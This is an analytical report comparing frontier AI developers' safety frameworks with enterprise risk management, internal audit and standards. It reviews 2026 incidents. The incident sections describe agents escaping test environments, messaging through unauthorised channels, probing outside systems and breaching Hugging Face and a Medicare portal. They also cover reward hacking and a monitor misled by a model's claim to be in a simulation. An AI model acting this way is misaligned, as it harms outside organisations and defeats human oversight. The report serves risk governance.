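Voluntary reporting has not closed the disclosure gap. Under the Hiroshima AI Process, which grew out of a G7 initiative, 24 organisations submitted reports in the first round, and reviewers found them hard to compare or verify. Version 2.0 of the reporting form, released in May 2026, includes a prompt for companies to describe situations in which their systems could pose intolerable risk, but none for stating which safeguard addresses which risk.

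Certification is a better sign that internal records exist. Anthropic holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. Saeri and colleagues note that the standard requires a statement listing every control, with a written reason for including or excluding it. It also requires documented risk assessments. Anthropic therefore very probably has written records that link risks to controls, though the certificate does not show whether those records include catastrophic risks or name an owner for each risk.

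### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

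The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). He also said he would name someone to oversee it. That may be Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom he chose on 4 October to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". It is unconfirmed whether the six companies have since hired auditors or set up new board committees.

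If the companies keep their word, the accord could improve risk management more than disclosure. A board committee could approve a risk appetite statement, and an auditor could check whether risk owners complete their actions on time, but the public would learn about either only if someone published the results. If a company had not stated a limit on risk, an auditor could confirm that managers had followed their procedures, but not that they had kept the risk within what the board was willing to accept.

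## What incidents and halted releases reveal

Incidents and halted releases give outsiders a rare view of how developers manage risk when making real decisions. For each of the five 2026 events below, we ask whether the developer had listed the risk beforehand, who owned the risk, whether a preset indicator triggered action, and how quickly the problem reached people who could deal with it.

| Event | Risk listed beforehand | Owner | Preset indicator | Speed |
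| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical cyber level | Yes | No individual named | Yes, described in words | Public the day after staff reached their conclusion |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | In general terms | No individual named | None published | Before release, internal dates unknown |
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | In general terms | Unclear between teams | Alerts, but no fixed response known | 46 days from first sighting to breach |
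| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | In general terms | No individual named | None known | 84 days from access to notification |
| Claude models breach outside organisations during tests | In general terms | Unclear between Anthropic and its partner | None known | Months to discover, then three days to begin notifying those affected by the first three incidents |

### Two releases that OpenAI held back

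Astra is the clearest case of a published limit affecting a developer's work. OpenAI applied a version of its Preparedness Framework that had been public since April 2025. On 6 August 2026, staff could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI then paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

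OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) says that some Astra training and evaluations already met the new requirements and continued, while a significant number of workloads remained paused. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical level and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards good enough for release. The limit therefore delayed the model by weeks.

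The description of the dangerous capability was public in advance, but the test scores that would indicate it and the level of safeguard performance required were not. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The refusal rate would make a good key control indicator (KCI), but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had set a minimum beforehand, or whether 80% would have been enough.

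It is also hard to know how much of the delay the threshold caused. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The company gave both Astra's capabilities and the Hugging Face breach as reasons for slowing down, but in its September account it linked the two-week pause to the breach. That accident may have influenced the schedule at least as much as the framework did.

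There is less evidence on GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the public release planned for October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

OpenAI is not known to have published a limit on how often a model may exceed its scope, so it is unclear whether the model failed a preset test or executives looked at the results and decided they were not good enough. Either way, OpenAI gave up a planned release for a safety reason, which is better evidence of a working risk appetite than a general promise to be careful. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had published the result beside Astra's on the same test, because readers could then see how much worse the newer model did.

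### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel, and cases of forbidden internet access |
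| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads responders to the evaluation, but on-call staff advise that it does not have to stop |
| 5 July | A second alert leads OpenAI to open a security incident and take the affected service offline |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents breach Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |

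OpenAI received a warning from its monitoring two weeks before the breach, but it seems to have had no rule about what had to happen next. The on-call staff faced a difficult decision, because a cyber evaluation is supposed to produce behaviour that looks like hacking, and an alert from one can look like a sign that the test is working. With a preset response, the decision would not have depended on how one shift read the situation.

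Information also failed to reach the right people. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message channel or realize how significant the agents' communication was. If one person had owned the risk of agents leaving their test environments, both the May team and the July responders would have known whom to tell. OpenAI may have had such an owner internally, but it doesn't mention one in its account.

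OpenAI had at least considered this kind of risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, noted that the new version gave prominence to misalignment during internal deployment. But OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its main training runs, which it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. A risk register that listed the controls for each environment would have made this gap visible.

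OpenAI also describes two trends that it found during its investigation, after the harm had occurred. Over a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and communicated without permission. Either rate could have served as a key risk indicator (KRI), with a level at which training had to pause.

A simpler warning sign was the number of tasks that might be impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. A developer could count unsolved tasks before a test begins and add supervision when their share is high.

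Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI said, more mildly, that in hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The dates support Axios' conclusion, although they can't show how obvious the danger looked to staff at the time.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent that was researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had found no evidence that patient records were accessed.

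OpenAI discovered the access in August while reviewing earlier model activity. It had logged the case by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Better monitoring could have shortened the 55 days before the log entry, but the 29 days after it depended on how OpenAI escalated a problem it already knew about.

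OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking is reasonable, because a false report would waste the agency's time, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning first and the details later. It notified Hugging Face the same day it found evidence of a connection, though Hugging Face had already disclosed an intrusion and could help confirm the facts.

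Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had acknowledged that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The Australian side was also slow, as OpenAI's message went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day and the agency took another five days to report the breach to the national cybersecurity centre.

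This case also shows why a safety framework can't replace company-wide risk management. OpenAI's frameworks focus on severe harm, and looking at aggregate health statistics falls far below their thresholds for deaths or economic damage. But the incident still led to a government investigation and questions about whether the company had broken Australian law. An enterprise risk register would normally include unauthorised access to other people's systems, with an owner and a deadline for telling those affected.

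### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity exercises, the earliest in April. The models were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic explained in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that neither it nor Irregular, the partner that ran the test environments, had known the connection was open.

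Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, not through an alarm. It started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure about Hugging Face, and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. It had found the incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations on 27 July, although it was still trying to reach one of them when it published its account. Anthropic responded quickly once it started looking, but the two organisations it had reached had not noticed anything themselves.

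Anthropic's first search missed some test runs. It found them in August while collecting records for an outside review by METR, and they included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case of similar severity. Without the request for an outside review, it might have found the January incident later.

Ownership of the control is the weakest point in this case. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with its partner, and either company could have checked it. The Responsible Scaling Officer is broadly responsible for safety policy, but that did not ensure that anyone verified this control. Anthropic has since said it is handling the fixes as if they were its responsibility alone, which is a sensible approach to a supplier's work.

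Anthropic had acted on warnings in other cases. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company undid three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February, after staff saw signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without properly doing its task. In April, the company froze changes to its main training environments for about a month because staff could no longer check new ones quickly enough. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems.

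The growing backlog of unchecked environments worked as an informal risk indicator, since it led to a halt. Anthropic has not published what backlog size would trigger another halt. The company also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. OpenAI had a similar problem on 27 June, when people had the information but misjudged it.

### How representative are these cases?

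Five events at two companies can't establish how well frontier developers usually manage risk. If OpenAI's staff had handled 99 other alerts correctly that summer, the public record would probably look the same, because companies rarely announce an alert that came to nothing. The record of pauses is biased the other way, because a company gains some credit by announcing a pause for safety but has little reason to announce that it considered one and decided against it.

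The highly visible Hugging Face breach also led developers to find several incidents that had gone unnoticed. Anthropic began its search because of the breach, and OpenAI found the Medicare access during a review that followed it. Developers that have disclosed nothing similar may have better controls, or they may not have searched as thoroughly.

Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, published an independent analysis of the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the May sighting and the decision of 27 June, which matter most for judging ownership and escalation. Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own account of those two events, although that account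 does not flatter the company.

Early accounts can also be wrong in good faith. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than a problem with its models. It later concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and behaved recklessly, and that its tests before release had not led it to expect problems this severe. Anthropic has given METR at least eight weeks of access to its staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents. With that access, METR could test the company's account more thoroughly than was possible in the seven-day review at OpenAI.

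### What the companies changed

OpenAI's most concrete change is a rule for responding to alarms. When its monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June staff needed a reason to stop the evaluation.

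This is closer to a working key risk indicator than most published capability thresholds, because it has continuous measurement, a trigger, a deadline and a default action. OpenAI has not published the exact trigger or how often an alarm has stopped a run, so its grade for risk indicators remains "partial elements only".

OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That may be true, but OpenAI refined the monitors for its investigation when it already knew what had happened. The 27 June alert came much earlier still and did not prevent the breach, so the 30-minute rule may matter more than the better detection.

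In August, OpenAI planned to specify which teams must respond to misaligned behaviour and who may pause work, notify affected parties or approve a restart. It was also developing severity levels that would require escalation. These plans directly address the failures of May and June, but they assign responsibility during an incident, whereas a risk owner is also responsible for the risk between incidents.

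Anthropic now uses a monitor that can block an agent's action before it takes effect, end the task and alert a person. It paused external cyber evaluations until partners had new rules in place, and it stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. Partners must now check before every evaluation that the test environment is properly closed, tell the model which systems it may target, and monitor the exercise throughout. Anthropic also asks them to confirm that each task has a solution, which addresses a factor in OpenAI's breach, where impossible tasks contributed.

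In Anthropic's tests of its monitors, the blocking monitor reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. A separate monitor, which reviews activity afterwards, accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation and so missed the case that most concerned the company. That miss would belong in a risk register, listed beside the monitor as a reason not to rely on it alone.

Anthropic's largest staffing change came before the disclosures. From April, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work. Most teams had returned by early summer. Anthropic admits that this effort left out evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The incidents were happening in that area. No comparable staffing figure is known for OpenAI.

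Few of these changes are known to have been written into the companies' safety frameworks. OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework, but no revision is known to have appeared. On 16 September, the company published a separate framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, which puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track" with an initial public notice "as soon as possible". Anthropic is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what to report and when. It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic has changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in response to the incidents.

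OpenAI has promised to publish and explain changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, but that promise is not known to cover the 30-minute alarm rule, which appears in a blog post and a technical report. The company could therefore drop the rule with less public notice than it has promised for changes to the framework.

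## How published practice compares with standard enterprise risk management

A fair comparison is between what AI developers publish and what companies in other industries publish, because almost any developer's website would look sparse next to a bank's internal files.

### What other industries disclose

Every listed company has to describe its main risks, and large banks often summarise their risk appetite in their annual reports too. Companies can also be quite open about how they check their risk management. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) uses documents from Monzo, a British bank, to trace how it moved internal audit from an outside provider to a shared arrangement and then largely in-house between 2018 and 2024.

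Full risk registers are seldom public. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had documented risk registers when hackers broke into its systems in 2017, but Gomez and colleagues rely on official investigations for this, not on the company's own reports. The investigators also found that Equifax had left known vulnerabilities unpatched. A company can therefore keep a register that outsiders never see and also fail to act on it.

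In aviation and nuclear power, regulators publish limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the British nuclear regulator, which treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Anyone can look up these limits, even if a plant keeps its own risk register private.

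By these norms, it is normal for an AI developer not to publish a risk register. But a developer that publishes no limit on risk and does not say who audits its risk management discloses less than large banks and listed companies often do. It may still have limits and audits that it does not disclose. If a company explains how it makes decisions and the explanation conflicts with the standard, that is better evidence of a gap in practice.

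### Six elements beyond the three tools

In standard ERM, people and procedures support the risk register, the appetite statement and the indicators. The table compares each of six of these supporting elements with the closest published example from an AI developer. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which appears in the table, is the global professional association for internal auditors.

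| Element | Source of the requirement | Closest published AI example | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combined view of all risks | COSO, which treats risks as a portfolio | Anthropic's Risk Reports, which cover all deployed models | A rule for adding risks together; less severe risks |
| Central risk function | Common practice in other industries, according to Campos and colleagues | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Responsibility for the company's other risks |
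| Senior risk officer who owns no risks | Campos and colleagues | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Separation from the decisions |
| Internal audit | IIA standards; New York Stock Exchange listing rules | Anthropic's roughly yearly outside check of its procedures | An audit team inside the company that reports to the board |
| Board-approved appetite | COSO; the Basel Committee, for operational risk at banks | The Anthropic board's approval of policy changes | An amount of risk for the board to approve |
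| Reporting of breaches | COSO, which calls for escalation when risk levels change | Anthropic's promise to tell its board promptly about violations that pose a material safety risk | A duty to report that risk has gone over a limit |

The combined view matters because several acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. Suppose a developer accepts a chance of 0.1% per year for each of four catastrophic scenarios and 0.2% for all of them together. Each scenario currently has a 0.08% chance, which is within its own limit. If the four are independent, the chance that at least one happens in a given year is 1 − 0.9992⁴, or about 0.32%, well over the combined limit. The total would be different if the scenarios shared a cause. For example, someone who stole the model weights could remove the safeguards against several scenarios at once, so the harms might occur together.

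Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks concentrate on individual risks and often leave out how to combine them. They explain that combining risks is difficult because a weighted sum needs a common scale, and a biological attack and a loss of public trust are hard to put on the same one. Some industries let a company accept one risk if it has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much, but that is harder to defend when different people bear the two risks.

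Campos and colleagues suggest treating the risk tolerance as a budget. A developer that wanted to improve its models' coding ability could allocate more of the budget to the risk of cyberattacks, leaving less for other risks. This would at least make executives state the trade-off, though somebody would still have to set the total.

A central risk function normally runs the risk management process, challenges managers' reasoning and prepares information for the board. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) found no public sign that frontier developers had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit function, and said it was unclear whether any had a central risk function. He updated the paper with sources from 2024, so the finding describes practice around that time.

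Developers have since published more about oversight. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, note that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives an oversight role to the Safety and Security Committee of its board. But they found that most frameworks describe resources vaguely or not at all, though the standards treat them as essential. A risk team with the right to challenge releases will rarely do so if it has too few people to review them.

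Developers that judge their models against competitors' models can point to a precedent in European transport. Under a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, a new system must bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. This is stricter than a typical marginal-risk clause. A railway could hardly use GAMAB to justify weaker brakes because a rival had fitted worse ones, but OpenAI may in some circumstances lower its safeguards after a competitor releases a less protected model.

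### The three lines model and Anthropic's officer

The three lines model is a way of dividing responsibility for risk within a company. According to Schuett, most listed companies have adopted it, and it is especially popular in finance.

- The first line consists of the people who build and sell the products. They make the decisions that create risk, and they are responsible for managing it.
- The second line consists of risk specialists who support the first line, monitor it and challenge it.
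- The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and reports directly to the board.

Schuett had already applied the model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), where he argued that it could close gaps in risk coverage and help boards oversee management. At an AI developer, the heads of research and product would be in the first line and a chief risk officer in the second.

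The chief risk officer, in the second line, tells the board how high the risks are. The head of internal audit, in the third line, reports how far the board can trust that account, and might warn, for example, that the method for rating risks is flawed. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on managers for information, so they need someone outside management to check it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is hard to place in this model. The officer makes the first-line decision, with the chief executive, on whether the risk in a Risk Report is acceptable, but also does the second-line work of overseeing how the company carries out its safety policy. Jared Kaplan was also Anthropic's chief science officer when the company gave him the post in 2024, and directing research at an AI developer is a first-line role.

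Suppose the officer approves a release in June because tests show that the filters stop 95% of attacks, and in September an engineer finds that the tests were too easy. Without a separate risk officer to ask why anyone accepted the tests, Anthropic's officer would have to question their own decision. The only more senior manager they could turn to would be the chief executive, who shared in that decision.

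There is a reasonable case for combining the roles, because an officer who signs off on every release can stop one rather than only advise against it. ISO's standards are also less demanding than the three lines model. According to a 2025 comparison by Ziosi and colleagues, the standards make top management accountable for managing risk and oversight bodies accountable for overseeing how it does so. Anthropic's structure meets that requirement, because the officer and the chief executive manage the risk while the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust oversee them.

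OpenAI's published structure is closer to the three lines model. Its Safety Advisory Group only advises, which puts it in the second line, but it has less power than Anthropic's officer. Neither company's safety framework describes a third line, though the confidential versions the companies prepare under the EU code may.

### The case for internal audit

Developers pay for several kinds of outside checking. Gomez and colleagues list METR's tests of dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research's tests for deception, Irregular's tests of hacking ability, and security certifications. In December 2025, they concluded that assurance "remains largely confined to narrow technical domains". They saw little evidence that anyone checked company-wide governance or whether developers followed their own safety frameworks.

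Anthropic's yearly outside check is of the second kind, so the finding is slightly out of date. But an internal audit team could investigate any process at any time, and would still be there six months later to check whether managers had fixed any problems it found.

Gomez and colleagues divide possible audits into three levels. The questions in the last column apply their scheme to events in 2026.

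| Level | What auditors check | How quickly findings go out of date | Question that an auditor could have asked in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Whether capability tests and filters are reliable | Quickly, as attackers find new methods | Would Astra still refuse 91.5% of cyber jailbreak requests if the attacks were new? |
| System | Access controls, monitoring and incident response | More slowly | Are the environments for Anthropic's cyber evaluations really cut off from the internet? |
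| Governance | Who decides, who hears about problems and whether the company follows its policy | Slowest | Who at OpenAI can stop an evaluation after an alert, and do they know it? |

System audits look especially useful after the incidents of 2026. They need fewer frontier AI specialists than model audits do, because auditors have checked access controls and monitoring at other companies for decades. For example, an auditor could have tested Claude's internet access without understanding how the model reasons.

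The levels depend on each other. Equifax had the documents that a governance audit looks for and still left its systems exposed. Gomez and colleagues also cite the Boeing 737 MAX case, in which auditors who looked at daily work found that staff systematically failed to follow written procedures. An audit of an AI developer that covered only its published framework could miss the same kind of failure.

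#### Timing, access and independence

Companies typically audit their high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days, so roughly three would appear between annual audits. They suggest yearly audits for governance and stable controls, more frequent ones for the areas that change fastest, and rapid reviews after unexpected events. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks and gives less certainty than a full audit. More frequent audits would take engineers away from safety work to answer questions and collect records.

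Access is a harder problem. Internal auditors normally have an unrestricted right to information, which at an AI developer could include model weights that would be very dangerous in the wrong hands. Developers can limit this exposure. OpenAI gave Apollo Research temporary, rate-limited access to the private reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models to look for signs of scheming. METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing its gpt-oss-120b model from documents alone, so it could comment on the method but not confirm the results.

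Gomez and colleagues think a permanent head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists offers the most flexibility. Employees could handle the most sensitive material, and the specialists would add expertise and make the findings more credible to outsiders. If the companies keep to it, the White House accord of September 2026 could help by providing a board committee for the head of internal audit to report to.

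Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it is only as good as the people who do it. Studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but fraud is a more familiar problem than a model that deceives its testers. Auditors may be more useful for examining incentives. A pause can cost a developer a great deal, so the people who assess its safeguards have a strong reason to find them adequate. An auditor could sit in on their meetings and ask what result would have led them to the opposite conclusion.

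### What safety frameworks and standards could learn from each other

Ziosi and colleagues (2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with ISO 31000 and related standards for AI, medical devices and product safety. Three of the authors work at SaferAI, and one of them, Siméon Campos, also led work on the risk management framework described earlier, so the comparison is not fully independent support for that framework. Several of the developers have since revised their frameworks.

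The standards are stronger on reasoning than the safety frameworks. Under them, an organisation should justify its criteria, state how uncertain its information is and turn its analysis into a judgement about likelihood and severity. The safety frameworks usually start with a fixed list of risks and seldom explain why thresholds are set where they are. They also leave it unclear whether a "high" level means the same amount of risk in two areas, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a board might treat very different dangers as equal.

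The medical device standard has a rule that AI developers could adopt almost unchanged. A manufacturer may reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically evaluating how the differences between the two could affect the hazards. AI developers also compare a new model with earlier or similar ones to decide how much testing it needs, but Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether the developers evaluated the differences as systematically. These differences matter because a new model may score about the same as its predecessor and still be more dangerous, for example because it can work unsupervised for longer.

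The developers' frameworks give more practical detail than the general standards. Microsoft looks for leading indicators of dangerous capabilities and tests in more depth if it finds them, a two-stage approach that the standards rarely include. Google gives models extra tools during tests to see what a finished product could do. Some developers have also set up channels for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000 does not explicitly address. ISO reviews its standards about every five years, so a developer that waited for the next edition would release several generations of models without updated guidance.

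### Does standard risk management suit unprecedented harm?

One objection to this comparison is that ERM works best for frequent, measurable losses. A bank that sees thousands of card frauds a month can soon check its loss estimate, but nobody can check an estimate for AI-assisted pandemics that way. Ziosi and colleagues accept in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that historical data on some severe AI risks are sparse or absent.

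Methods from nuclear power and aviation offer a partial answer, since both industries manage accidents too rare to estimate from past counts. Engineers use event trees to trace a fault forward to its possible consequences, and fault trees to trace an accident back to its causes. They estimate the probability of each step separately and then combine the estimates.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a reactor loses its normal cooling once every ten years. An accident follows only if the main emergency pump fails, which happens 1 time in 1,000, and the backup pump also fails, which happens 1 time in 100. The yearly probability of an accident is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in a million. If both pumps depend on one power supply that fails 1 time in 1,000, the probability rises to about 1 in 10,000. If every such accident killed someone, the risk would rise from the level below which the British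 regulator considers it broadly acceptable to the level above which it considers it unacceptable. The engineers would find the shared power supply without waiting for an accident.

Researchers have started to do the same for AI. In one approach, they break an attack into steps, estimate how often each step succeeds without AI, and use test scores to estimate how much an AI model would help. Ziosi and colleagues report that researchers have applied this approach to nine models of cyber risk. Cyber risk is relatively easy to estimate because attacks happen all the time. Loss of control over an AI system has no comparable record, so estimates would depend much more on expert judgement.

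The British nuclear limits also offer a way to manage risks that are hard to measure. Between the unacceptable and the broadly acceptable levels, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An AI developer whose risk estimate is very wide could adopt a similar rule and keep strengthening its safeguards until the cost was out of proportion to the benefit, even if it could not show exactly where the risk lay between the two levels.

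The analogy is weaker on who sets the risk limit, because an AI developer sets its own and bears the losses from any delay. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should set the limit for AI too, through a democratic process, and that until they do, developers should publish their own limits and consult the public.

Much of ERM does not depend on probabilities. On 27 June, OpenAI did not need an estimate of catastrophic risk to have a rule about who must stop an evaluation after an alert, and Anthropic and Irregular did not need one to agree on who would check the internet connection. The objection is a good reason to be cautious about numerical limits and combined totals, but not to go without named owners, escalation rules or internal audit.

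A more serious problem is that ERM, like the risk factors in investor filings, can leave out losses that fall mainly on the public, even when a developer follows it carefully. ISO 31000 defines risk in terms of the organisation's own objectives, and one standard method bases risk limits on how much risk the organisation can bear without endangering its stability. For this reason, Ziosi and colleagues prioritise ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to safety in standards that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. A developer that adopted ERM would need to treat harm to the public as a separate category, with a limit that did not depend on what the company stood to lose.
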